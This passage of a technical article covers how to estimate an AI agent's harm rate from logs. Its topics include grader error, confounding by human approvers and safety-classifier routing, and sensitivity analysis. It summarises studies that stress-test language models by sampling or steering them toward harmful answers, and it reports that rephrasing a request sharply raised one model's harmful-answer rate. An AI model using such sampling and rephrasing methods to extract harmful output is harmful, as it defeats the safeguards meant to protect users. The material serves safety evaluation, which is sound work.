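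Splitting the log works for weighted estimates with known probabilities but not for predictions from a fitted model, as Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. Models fitted on the two halves can have the same bias. For example, the faulty regression described earlier would put the new cloud agent's harm rate at about 1.29% on either half. A search for the best policy then favours actions whose results both models predict too optimistically.

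Bastani and colleagues simulated assigning refugees to cities in a world where no method could beat random assignment. They still estimated employment gains of around 60% when they used model-based evaluation, similar to the 22–75% in published studies of real refugees. This doesn't prove that the published gains are false, and one of the teams behind those studies has since established gains with a model-free method. Bastani and colleagues also found 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*, 53 of which relied on model-based evaluation.

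Selection can also favour policies that are easy to evaluate. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) found that selection by importance weighting picked the easiest candidate to evaluate about 1.8 times as often as that candidate was the best. If the logs have gaps, selection can instead favour policies that are hard to evaluate. For example, if the old cloud agent never proceeded after a warning, a version that always does so would have the lowest estimated harm rate of all, 0.12%, although its true rate is 3.72%.

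A developer can avoid this by choosing the version with the lowest valid upper limit. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024) tested a similar rule on sets of four candidates. With the paper's own upper limit, the rule never selected a policy that performed worse than the old one. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh build a performance requirement into the search for a new policy. The user sets a minimum performance and an acceptable error probability, and the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with at most that probability.

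### When grader errors outnumber harms

All these limits assume correct labels. For a grader that makes mistakes, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the relation

flagged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate,

where FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless episodes that the grader flags, and TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful ones that it flags. Suppose the new agent does 300,000 jobs with a true harm rate of 1 in 100,000, and the grader catches every harm but has an FPR of 0.1%. It flags about 303 jobs, of which three are harmful. The flagged rate is 0.101%, about 100 times the truth.

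The evaluator could subtract the FPR, but would need to know it extremely accurately. Even a standard error as large as the harm rate would require people to label about 10 million harmless episodes. Having people check the 303 flagged jobs would take far less work. If they confirm three harms, the 95% upper limit is 2.6 in 100,000. That limit assumes the grader missed no harms. If it caught only half of them, the limit would double, and the evaluator can't tell from three confirmed cases what share it caught. The developer could estimate that share by planting known harms, provided they resemble the real ones.

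Feng and colleagues test whether a failure rate is below a set limit. They estimate both grader rates from a small human-labelled sample and widen the margin to allow for errors in those estimates. Their test suits common failures better than rare ones. One of their illustrations uses a limit of 25% and 100 human labels. At a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no harms, so it couldn't be used to estimate the TPR. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) supplements the human labels with assumed limits on the grader's errors.

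Confidence intervals that ignore grader error can be worthless. Landesberg and Narayan calculated 95% intervals from a model grader's raw scores in 50 runs, and none contained the true value. When they calibrated the scores against a small set of trusted labels and allowed for uncertainty in the calibration, about 95% of the intervals contained it.

### Looking for rare failures in the new model

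A developer that can run the new model in a test environment doesn't have to wait for rare failures to appear by chance. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) begins by showing how much ordinary tests miss. The researchers gave five models 313 harmful requests. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most probable next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

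They then estimated these probabilities by importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and applied importance weights to the harmful answers. The altered model takes the place of the logging policy, but the evaluator designs it to cover the harm. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

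An estimate for one wording of a request can be far off for another. Rephrasing a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised one model's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers, not on agents that take many steps.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the altered model instead, adjusting its weights until the rare event becomes common while limiting how far it drifts from the original. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. The events were artificial, such as the appearance of a chosen token, and the models had at most 2.6 billion parameters. The estimates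 were also rough. With 128 samples each, the 95th-percentile error for the rarest events on the smaller model averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. If the altered model's samples miss one of the ways to fail, the estimate will usually be too low while the effective sample size still looks adequate, as with a gap in agent logs.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which does not require an altered model. It pauses a batch of unfinished responses at intervals, copies the ones that seem to be heading for the rare event and drops some of the others. Suppose five of 100 responses look dangerous, and each response represents 1% of the probability. The method might continue ten copies of each dangerous response, with each copy representing 0.1%, and 50 of the other responses, each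 now representing 1.9%. The estimate is unbiased even if the guesses about which responses are dangerous are poor, but it then varies more.

The best method depends on how much overestimates and underestimates matter. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that searching for inputs that trigger a rare output often finds none, which gives an estimate of zero. Their method often did best when both kinds of error counted equally, but a different method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted much more, as they should in a release decision.

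Evaluators can extrapolate to the rarest failures instead of sampling them directly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability *p* that each test query produces a given behaviour, then convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the riskiest queries, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of queries expected in use. In 86% of misuse tests, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

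In Jones and colleagues' tests of the riskiest single query, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, so it can't serve as a 95% upper limit. They also assume the test queries come from the same distribution as those in use. The old cloud agent's logs could supply a realistic sample of new jobs, but the situations partway through those jobs would still be ones the old agent created.

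## How unrecorded causes enter agent logs

The confidence limits in the previous section allow for chance but not for hidden confounding, which arises when something missing from the log influenced both an action and its outcome. Hidden confounding is almost always present in medical records. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* gives the example of patients who arrive at an emergency department with sepsis, often with no existing record at that hospital. Undiagnosed heart failure can delay the sepsis diagnosis, and therefore the antibiotics, while also making the patient more likely to die. Patients who get antibiotics late may then die more often partly because they were sicker to begin with.

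An AI agent's log can avoid this problem if it stores the model's entire input and nothing else affects the choice of action. Sequential exchangeability then holds by design, because the software picks each action using a random number unrelated to the customer's account. The log can omit facts about the account that the agent couldn't see.

In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) make the same argument about recommendation systems that choose at random with known probabilities, where the condition holds "by construction". The condition also holds under greedy decoding, but greedy decoding leaves the gaps in coverage described earlier.

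### An approver who knows more than the log

Suppose that after every warning, a human approver decides whether the old cloud agent may proceed alone or must ask the customer. Half of the warnings concern live systems and half concern test systems. The approver knows the type of system, but the log doesn't show it. The approver lets the agent proceed in 2% of live cases and 18% of test cases. Proceeding causes harm 55% of the time on live systems and 5% of the time on test systems, while asking leads to harm 1% of the time on either. The new agent will run without the approver and proceed after half of the warnings for each type of system.

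| Jobs that proceed after a warning | Old: jobs | Old: harms | New: jobs | New: harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live systems | 30 | 16.5 | 900 | 495 |
| Test systems | 270 | 13.5 | 900 | 45 |
| Both | 300 | 30 | 1,800 | 540 |

The evaluator sees only the old agent's totals, 300 jobs and 30 harms, which are the same as in the running example. The g-formula, weighting and doubly robust estimates are therefore still 2.10%, and the coverage checks give the same results as before. The new agent's true harm rate is 5.7%, and more logged jobs would not bring the estimates closer to it.

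Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, gives a formula for the error. To find the true average outcome of an action, the analyst would have to multiply each logged outcome by

π_old(*a* | *h*) / π_old(*a* | *h*, *u*),

where *u* is the unrecorded variable. This ratio is 0.10 / 0.02 = 5 for live systems and 0.10 / 0.18 = 0.56 for test systems. The 30 logged harms become 16.5 × 5 + 13.5 × 0.56 = 90, so the true risk of proceeding after a warning is 90 in 300, or 30%, instead of the recorded 10%.

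If the approver had ignored the kind of system, both ratios would be 1. If proceeding were equally risky on both kinds, the ratios would cancel out. An unrecorded variable therefore causes this bias only if it is linked to both the action and the outcome. Here the approver's caution made proceeding look safe, because the agent rarely proceeded where doing so was most dangerous.

Bruns-Smith's formula assumes that the hidden variable takes a new, independent value at each decision. But many hidden variables, such as a patient's social circumstances or the kind of system in a long cloud job, persist across decisions. Earlier events then carry information about the hidden variable. If the old agent acted at random, weights for whole episodes remain valid, but methods that use only the current state can still be biased.

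### Inputs missing from the log

Privacy rules and technical limits remove a lot from real logs. For their OpenAI study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues automatically removed identifying information and left out temporary chats, business and API traffic, and conversations with file attachments. Leaving out whole conversations changes the mix of tasks. Removing part of a conversation and keeping the rest can cause confounding, depending on what the missing part contained.

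| Missing from the cloud logs | Confounds if, for example | Does not confound if, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions from the agent's operator | They tell the agent to be careful because the system is live | They only set the tone of its messages |
| The agent's memory of earlier sessions | It mentions an earlier accident on the same account | It holds only the customer's preferred language |
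| Attached files | A file lists volumes that are still in use | The file has no bearing on the risk |
| Redacted names | An account name shows that the system is live | The name says nothing about the risk |

An omission from the logs can make an estimate wrong even if it doesn't cause confounding. For example, an instruction about tone changes the probability of every sentence, so an evaluator who recomputes the old model's probabilities without that instruction will get the wrong importance weights.

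### Filters and routers

An agent's behavior often depends on decisions made outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and frontier AI development, as well as attempts to copy the model. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, and the app notifies the user. By default, the API blocks the request and returns a reason. Developers can choose an automatic fallback instead, and the response then records the switch.

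The classifiers also check memory, connected services, search results and files, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. After a switch, the conversation stays with Opus unless the user changes back. A log that records only the model selected at the start would therefore name the wrong model for the rest of the conversation. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers had the same problem when some of their test prompts for Fable 5 were refused or answered by Opus 4.8.

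Customers could not identify every intervention from their own records. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable's original safeguard against frontier AI development weakened answers without notifying the user, in an estimated 0.03% of traffic. According to the system card's changelog, Anthropic had replaced this safeguard with a visible fallback by June 11, two days after the card's original date.

A filter confounds the estimate if it reacts to an unlogged file that also signals danger, because the file then affects both the action and the risk of harm. If the filter reads only logged text and always treats the same text the same way, exchangeability still holds, but the logs have a structural gap because they contain no Fable answers to flagged requests.

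Filters also change over time. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August 2026, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Several outside cloud platforms were due to receive the update later, so for a time the same request could get a different model depending on the platform. An evaluator who pools logs from that period needs to know the platform as well as the date.

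Other routers choose a model by task difficulty. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, note that if harder questions go to a larger model, a simple comparison can make that model look worse than a smaller one. They leave open whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to correct for this. Jarmak describes the opposite effect on the model that keeps the easy work. Its logs make its tasks look simpler than they would be without the router. If staff had quietly taken over the cloud agent's riskiest jobs, its logs would understate the danger when a new agent has to do every job.

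### Users, versions and human operators

Users can also make the choices recorded in logs. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes a reader who likes concise prose, chooses a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly. The reader's taste affects both the choice of model and the score. In coding, a repository's difficulty may affect both which assistant a developer uses and whether the assistant's changes work. If users chose a model for reasons unrelated to the result, such as the order of a menu, their choices would not cause confounding.

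Pooling logs from several versions of an agent causes confounding when something else that affects harm changed at the same time as the version. The version alone is not a confounder, because it can affect harm only through the agent's recorded actions. Suppose version 1 often proceeded after warnings and version 2 rarely did, and version 2 was released on the day the cloud provider began keeping deleted volumes for a week. Most logged cases of proceeding would then come from before the provider's change, when deletion was more dangerous, so proceeding would look riskier than it now is. Timestamps would show that the two changes coincided, but the evaluator could separate their effects only if both versions had run under the same deletion rules. Williams and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they compared misbehaviour within and between releases, because OpenAI had also updated its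 system prompts.

Logs of human operators are the most similar to medical records, which leave out things clinicians act on, such as how a patient looks and conversations nobody writes down. Drivers react to horns and screeching tyres, but *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that a car that relies on cameras or laser sensors doesn't pick up these sounds. The sounds are confounders because they make a driver brake and also signal a likely collision, so braking looks more dangerous than it is. A song on the radio might change how someone drives, but it would be a confounder only if it were also linked to the danger in some way other than through the driving.

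### When the new agent reacts to something the log omits

A missing input can mislead the evaluator even if the old agent's choices were completely random. Suppose the old cloud agent proceeded after a random 10% of warnings, with no approver, and redaction then removed the account names that show which systems are live. Because nothing confounds the old agent's choices, the evaluator can correctly estimate from the log that the risk of proceeding was 30%. But the new agent will see the account names when it runs, while the evaluator knows only that it will proceed after half of all warnings.

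| New agent | Proceeds on live systems | Proceeds on test systems | True harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the name | 50% | 50% | 5.7% |
| More careful with live systems | 10% | 90% | 2.1% |
| Less careful with live systems | 90% | 10% | 9.3% |

The estimate from the logs is 5.7% for all three agents. Neither randomising the old agent's actions nor running the new model on the redacted text can fix this, because the log no longer shows how the new agent's choices relate to the risk. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* and Bruns-Smith both avoid the problem by assuming that the new policy does not depend on anything unrecorded. An evaluator of language-model agents should check that assumption by comparing the log's fields with the input the new model will receive after release.

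### Logging practices that prevent confounding

The surest remedy is to store the model's full input at the moment it acts. Rebuilding the input later can fail because the data have changed. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) reports this problem in Microsoft's news recommendations, where separate processes could update users' browsing histories and click statistics. The paper's system saves the context, the action and its probability at the time of the decision, then adds the outcome. It waits equally long for every outcome so that actions with quick results are not over-represented. If privacy rules forbid storing a name, the cloud developer could replace it with a label such as "live account", which keeps the information relevant to risk.

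The log also needs to identify every person or program that helped choose the action. On Microsoft's MSN site, editors sometimes locked a story into position, and Agarwal and colleagues note that typical systems record only the editors' override. Jarmak recommends storing the chosen route and the reason for it in the same event. For an agent, this would mean logging the action the model proposed, each person or filter that changed it, the filter's version, and the action the software carried out.

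If the approver in the example had entered "live" or "test" as a reason, the evaluator could have separated the two kinds of job and obtained an estimate of 5.7%. That estimate would be much less precise, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points instead of 0.37, because the agent proceeded on a live system in only about 30 logged jobs. Without the recorded reason, the evaluator could not see this shortage of data or the higher risk.

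Recording probabilities when the choice is made can correct the weights even when the reason must stay out of the log. Suppose software had applied the approver's rule by drawing a random number and had stored the probability it used, 0.02 or 0.18. For the agent that ignores the kind of system, the ratios for proceeding would be 0.5 / 0.02 = 25 and 0.5 / 0.18 = 2.8, and weighting would give 5.7%. The g-formula would still give 2.10%, so comparing the two estimates would reveal that a cause was hidden. Probabilities fitted to the log afterwards, like those that Ozolcer and Bae used for their health coach, cannot do this. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would estimate that the cloud agent proceeds after 10% of warnings, so the error would remain.

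The probability that a human approver will allow an action is not known, but a developer can randomise a small share of approvers' decisions. If a coin toss replaced the approver after 1% of warnings, it would affect about 30 of the 10,000 jobs, and the agent would proceed in 15 of them. The developer would expect four or five harmful deletions, compared with one or two if the recorded risk of 10% were right. This would strongly suggest that something is missing from the log, but the test would cause about four extra deletions. The developer could not reasonably randomise requests that a filter blocks as clearly dangerous, so the gap would remain for those requests.

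Douglas and colleagues work out which random choices give the most precise estimate. For a known new policy, the best probability of each action is proportional to the new policy's probability of taking it times the square root of the chance that it leads to the outcome. In one of their simulations, 1,000 records from a logging policy that favoured promising recommendations were as informative as 100,000 from uniform random choice. Their outcome is a success, such as a user playing a song. If the outcome is harm, the same rule shifts probability towards riskier actions. With the recorded risks of 10% and 1%, it would make the cloud agent proceed after 76% of warnings, more often than the new agent would. A developer would have to combine the rule with a limit on harm.

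Jin and Syrgkanis show that when users choose the model, a small randomised experiment can be enough to estimate each model's value if the developer can also rerun each model on stored prompts. The experiment shows how people score a given answer when they did not choose the model, and the reruns show which answers each model gives. Averaging the scores over those answers yields the model's value, provided the experiment covers similar prompts and answers. The large log then only helps reduce random error. They compared six ways of using it, and none was best in every test. Their proof covers only single answers, so it would not apply to a long agent job, where a user's hidden traits can shape what the model sees next.

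None of these practices can recover causes that are missing from an existing log. For such a log, the evaluator can only ask how strong the missing causes would have to be to change the release decision.

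## Measuring how much hidden confounding a conclusion can bear

An evaluator who can't rule out hidden confounding can calculate how strong it would have to be to reverse a release decision. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. The evaluator sets a limit on the strength of the confounding, finds the lowest and highest harm rates that fit both the log and the limit, and then relaxes the limit until the decision changes.

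### A limit on the odds

The odds-ratio sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, limits how far a hidden variable can shift the odds of an action. Let *e* be the probability of the action given the recorded history, and *e*ᵤ its probability given the hidden variable *u* as well. As Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, state it, the model requires

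1/Λ ≤ [*e*ᵤ / (1 − *e*ᵤ)] / [*e* / (1 − *e*)] ≤ Λ.

If Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Λ is 2 and the recorded probability is 10%, the probability in any particular job could be from 5.3% to 18.2%. The evaluator doesn't have to say what the hidden variables are or how many there are.

For one yes-or-no decision, the limits on harm follow in a few lines. The odds against the action are (1 − *e*ᵤ)/*e*ᵤ, which equals 1/*e*ᵤ − 1. The model therefore keeps 1/*e*ᵤ − 1 between (1/*e* − 1)/Λ and Λ(1/*e* − 1), which is how Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, limit each weight. Multiplying by *e* and then adding *e* gives limits on *e*/*e*ᵤ, the ratio by which an analyst would have to multiply each logged outcome to remove the confounding:

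*e* + (1 − *e*)/Λ ≤ *e*/*e*ᵤ ≤ *e* + Λ(1 − *e*).

Suppose a share *p* of the logged jobs with this action ended in harm. The true risk is highest if all the harmful jobs have the largest possible ratio, so it is at most *p* × [*e* + Λ(1 − *e*)]. By the same reasoning, it is at least *p* × [*e* + (1 − *e*)/Λ].

The ratios must also average 1 over the logged jobs with the action. Ignoring such constraints can make the limits far too wide. In an example from Dorn and Guo, half of the people at every level of a recorded trait receive a treatment. With Λ = 2, an older method allows a true probability of one-third for everyone below the average level and two-thirds for everyone above it. Both satisfy the odds limit, but two-thirds of the people above the average would then have received the treatment, when only half did. Applying the constraint within each recorded situation rules this out, but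 it doesn't change the upper limit for the cloud agent's decision to proceed after a warning unless Λ exceeds 9.

### The approver example

In the previous section's example, a human approver knew which warnings concerned live systems, and the log did not. The log shows that the old agent proceeded after 10% of warnings and that 10% of those jobs ended in harm. These jobs would make up 18% of the new agent's, and all its other jobs contribute 0.305 percentage points to its harm rate. The upper limit on the new agent's harm rate is therefore

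0.305% + 18% × 10% × (0.1 + 0.9Λ) = 0.485% + 1.62% × Λ.

For the lower limit, 1/Λ replaces Λ.

| Λ | Possible probability of proceeding in one job | New agent's harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.1% |
| 1.55 | 6.7% to 14.7% | 1.5% to 3.0% |
| 2 | 5.3% to 18.2% | 1.3% to 3.7% |
| 3.2 | 3.3% to 26% | 1.0% to 5.7% |
| 5.4 | 2% to 38% | 0.8% to 9.3% |

The approver let the agent proceed in 2% of live cases, which corresponds to a Λ of about 5.4. The true harm rate, 5.7%, is well inside the range for that value. The upper limit is higher than the truth because it assumes that the approver could identify exactly the jobs that would end in harm, while knowing that a system is live predicts harm only imperfectly. (Confounding could also affect the recorded risk of asking. At Λ = 2, allowing for this raises the upper limit by only 0.02 points.)

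If the developer will release the new agent only when its harm rate is below 3%, the estimate of 2.1% meets the requirement, but that conclusion no longer holds once Λ reaches 1.55. The evaluator should report this break-even value alongside the estimate. The finding that the new agent is more dangerous than the old one, whose harm rate was 0.70% in the same log, is much more robust and holds until Λ is about 7.

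These limits ignore sampling error. If the developer requires a 95% upper confidence limit below 3%, the break-even value drops from 1.55 to about 1.1. Shen, Bacak and Kennedy (2026) report a similar drop in *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects*, where they study whether being a victim of violence makes adolescents more likely to offend later. Their finding, based on complete records for 3,781 people, held for confounding up to 3 on a related scale, but only up to 2.1 once they allowed for sampling error.

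That scale is Rosenbaum's Γ, which is easy to confuse with Λ. Λ compares the odds for one hidden value with the odds in the log, while Γ compares the odds for any two hidden values. The approver's odds of allowing the agent to proceed are 10.8 times as high for test systems as for live ones, so Γ is 10.8, whereas Λ for the same behaviour is 5.4. For a given Λ, Γ can be as high as Λ².

### Is the break-even value plausible?

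*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an estimate trustworthy when the range is narrow. But an evaluator can make any range narrow by choosing a small Λ, so they need to justify the value they choose.

A common way to judge how much hidden confounding is plausible is to treat recorded variables as if they had been hidden. The evaluator leaves one field out of the model of the old agent's choices, refits the model, and measures how far the odds of the logged actions move. Kallus and Zhou did this with records of hormone therapy. Omitting most variables changed the odds by a factor of between 0.8 and 1.2, but omitting age changed them more. They reasoned that if nothing missing from the records was as informative as age, it would be enough to guard against confounding of about that size. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) suggests also leaving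 out groups of correlated variables, which may resemble a hidden cause better than a single field does.

In the cloud logs, Λ depends on which field is left out. Leaving out the agent's first action doesn't change the odds of proceeding after a warning, so Λ is 1, but leaving out the warning itself changes those odds by a factor of up to 26. A hidden variable with only a small part of the warning's influence would push Λ above 1.55, so a release decision whose break-even value is 1.55 is fragile.

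The benchmark can also make hidden confounding look too small, since a log may contain many fields that hardly affected the approver and lack the one that did. Interviews can help the evaluator choose a more realistic Λ, for example if approvers say they are far stricter with live systems. The evaluator has to choose Λ only for steps where a person or an unlogged input influenced the choice, since Λ is 1 for fully logged random choices.

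#### E-values

Epidemiologists often report an E-value instead. VanderWeele and Ding's measure gives the smallest risk ratio that a hidden cause would need with both the action and the outcome to explain away an observed association. For an observed risk ratio *R* above 1,

E = *R* + √(*R*(*R* − 1)).

After a warning, proceeding is ten times as risky as asking in the cloud logs, so the E-value is 19.5. That is high, but it only concerns whether proceeding is dangerous at all, and the developer needs to know whether proceeding is more dangerous than it looks. The harm rate reaches 3% if the true ratio is 15 instead of 10. To hide that 1.5-fold difference, a hidden cause needs risk ratios of only 2.4 with both the action and the outcome. The kind of system easily exceeds this threshold, since live systems are 5.4 times as common among the jobs where the agent asked as among those where it proceeded,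 and proceeding on them is 11 times as risky as on other systems.

E-values limit the hidden cause's links with both the action and the outcome, whereas Λ limits only its link with the action, so the analysis assumes the worst case for the outcome. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) extends E-values to treatments that change over time. It calculates how much confounding at each stage of follow-up would eliminate the estimated effect. An evaluator could use this to find which step of a job most needs better logging.

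### When every decision may be confounded

Small errors in each decision's probability multiply over an episode. If the recorded probability of an action is one-half and Λ is 1.1, the ratio for that decision can be at most 5% too low. Fifty decisions, each with the largest such error, would make the episode's weight too low by a factor of 11.

A hidden variable that lasts for the whole episode can produce this pattern. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* describes a case where a hidden coin toss determines the outcome and the actions have no effect on it. Suppose heads means success, and the old policy chooses option A with probability 59% on heads and 41% on tails, which is a Γ of 2. After ten decisions, the episodes in which it always chose A are 32 times as likely to be heads as tails. An evaluator with unlimited logs would conclude that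 always choosing A succeeds 97% of the time and never choosing it succeeds 3% of the time, even though both policies succeed half the time.

#### One confounded decision

Namkoong and colleagues therefore assume that the hidden variable influences the old policy at only one known step, although it may persist and affect everything afterwards. Their method finds the worst outcomes compatible with Γ at that step and uses ordinary importance weights for the other steps. This would suit a cloud job in which a person decides at the start whether the agent may work directly and fully logged software makes every later choice, but not one in which a person watches throughout and can step in at any time.

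The paper tests the method on two medical simulators. In the first, doctors treat sepsis in up to five steps, and hidden information influences only the initial choice of antibiotics. With a true Γ of 5, the doctors give antibiotics to some patients with probability 69% and to others with probability 31%. For any assumed Γ up to 5.6, the method could still show that giving antibiotics immediately was better. A simpler bound, which multiplies or divides every outcome by Γ, could no longer show this at an assumed Γ of 1.75.

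The second simulator covers speech therapy for children with autism. Clinicians decide after 12 weeks whether to add a speech device for children who started with behavioural therapy, and they may sense which children it will help. When this adaptive plan was worse than using the device from the beginning, the standard estimate still ranked it higher, but the new bounds at Γ = 2 showed that confounding could explain the apparent advantage. In a version without confounding, the new bounds could certify the adaptive plan's advantage up to a Γ of 2.78, whereas the simpler bound could do so only up to 1.32. Poor coverage made estimation difficult beyond ten steps, and the method can't solve the optimisation problem that results from allowing even two to five confounded decisions.

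#### A hidden variable with no memory

*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) allows confounding at every step of a process that runs indefinitely. The method limits the confounding with Λ and reweights states by how often each policy visits them. Its key assumption is that the ratio between the two policies' visits to a state is the same for every value of the hidden variable. In a small example with two states, the range contained the true value once Λ reached 3, the actual strength of the confounding. Exact calculation is practical only when there are few states, so Kallus and Zhou use an approximate search for larger problems.

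They say the assumption allows either a fresh hidden value at each step or a fixed trait. Bruns-Smith reads it as covering only fresh values. Bruns-Smith's reading seems safer, because a fixed trait that changes how the old agent acts will usually also change which situations it reaches. In a cloud job, momentary server load might be close to a fresh value at each step, but the kind of system is a fixed trait.

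Bruns-Smith also assumes that the hidden variable takes a fresh value at each step, and compares two kinds of bound for episodes of limited length. The model-free bound works backwards like fitted Q evaluation, but at each step it takes the worst average that Λ allows. The model-based bound adds a second number, Δ, which limits how far the hidden variable can shift the odds of what happens next. In four simulated tasks, the new policy was better than the old one when there was no confounding. The model-free bound could show this up to a Λ of 6 in one task, but only up to values below 3 in the other three. In a grid-navigation task, the model-based bound with Δ = 2 still showed that the new policy was better at every Λ tested, up to 10. This improvement depends on the quality of the expert knowledge used to set Δ.

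The next table gives Bruns-Smith's comparison with the method of Namkoong and colleagues when only the first step is confounded. Higher values are better, and the last two columns are lower limits on the new policy's value.

| Task | Old policy | New policy, ignoring confounding | Limit if the variable may persist | Limit if its values are fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
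| Graph | −0.18 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Mountain car | −18.2 | −15.7 | −64.5 | −16.0 |
| Grid navigation | −0.50 | −0.36 | −2.39 | −0.41 |

In the last two tasks, the new policy can be proved better only if the hidden variable has no memory. If the hidden variable persists from step to step, as the kind of system would, an evaluator who assumes no memory for convenience gets a tight limit that may be wrong.

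#### What recent work adds

*Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (Tan, 2023) extends the odds-ratio model to several decisions, with a separate Λ for each. The extension limits how strongly each action can depend on the potential outcome, so it needs no assumption about whether the hidden variable persists. It covers fixed plans, such as "always proceed", but not policies that respond to events. Shen and colleagues derive the tightest bounds of this kind for policies that multiply the old policy's odds of an action, but as of January 2026 they had no practical way to calculate these bounds from data. They also found that a smaller change of policy doesn't always give a narrower range, because uncertainty about both actions contributes to the range.

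Other methods don't require choosing a Λ. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes only that rewards have a known minimum and maximum, and trains a policy against the worst environment that fits the logs. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), a doctoral thesis, also gives bounds that hold for hidden confounding of any strength. Such bounds can be very wide. In the cloud logs, the old agent proceeded after a tenth of the warnings, and the risk in those cases was 10%. With no assumption about the other nine-tenths of warnings, the overall risk of proceeding could be anything from 1% to 91%.

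### Using extra data

According to *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026), confounded logs can give a single value for a policy only with further causal assumptions or auxiliary variables. An agent's log may already contain some of these variables, and the developer can create others.

#### Negative controls

A negative control is a measurement that the action could not have affected but that shares the action's hidden causes. In the approver example, the evaluator could check whether each account had an incident in the month before the job. Suppose 20% of live systems and 2% of test systems had one. The rate would be 3.8% among jobs where the agent proceeded after a warning and 11.8% among those where it asked. Proceeding can't have prevented an earlier incident, so the gap shows that the approver used information missing from the log.

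The check assumes that the hidden cause also affects the control. It would miss the confounding if approvers were reacting to tonight's maintenance schedule, which is unrelated to last month's incidents. It would also mislead if the evaluator counted incidents during the job, because the agent might have caused them.

#### Proxies for the hidden variable

A proxy is a noisy sign of the hidden variable. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of using a patient's other illnesses as a proxy for frailty. Suppose a tag that survived redaction appears on 80% of live systems and 20% of test systems. Because the tag is often wrong, treating it as an ordinary recorded variable raises the estimated risk of proceeding only from 10% to 13%, when the true risk is 30%.

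Knowing the tag's error rates solves the problem. Of the 300 logged jobs that proceeded after a warning, 78 have the tag. If *L* of the 300 were on live systems, then 0.8*L* + 0.2(300 − *L*) = 78, so *L* is 30. Of the 30 harms, 15.9 are expected to have the tag, so the same calculation gives 16.5 harms on live systems. The risk is therefore 55% on live systems and 5% on test systems. Half of all warnings concern live systems, so the average risk is 30%, which is the correct value.

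When the error rates are unknown, a second proxy can substitute for them under further conditions. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses this approach to recover expected rewards from logs with a hidden context. Its invertibility condition roughly requires the proxies to distinguish the hidden values. For example, the equation above would be unsolvable if the tag appeared on half the systems of each kind. Kallus and Zhou point out that a condition of this kind in effect requires a proxy for every hidden confounder. The correction for the tag's errors also fails if those errors depend on the outcome, for example because engineers add the tag to an account after an accident.

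#### Randomised routing as an instrument

An instrument is something that changes the action at random and affects the outcome only through the action. For example, a developer might send each warning at random to a strict or a lenient approver. The added risk of proceeding is then the difference in harm between the two approvers, divided by the difference in how often the agent proceeds. This works if proceeding adds the same risk to every job, even if some jobs start out riskier than others.

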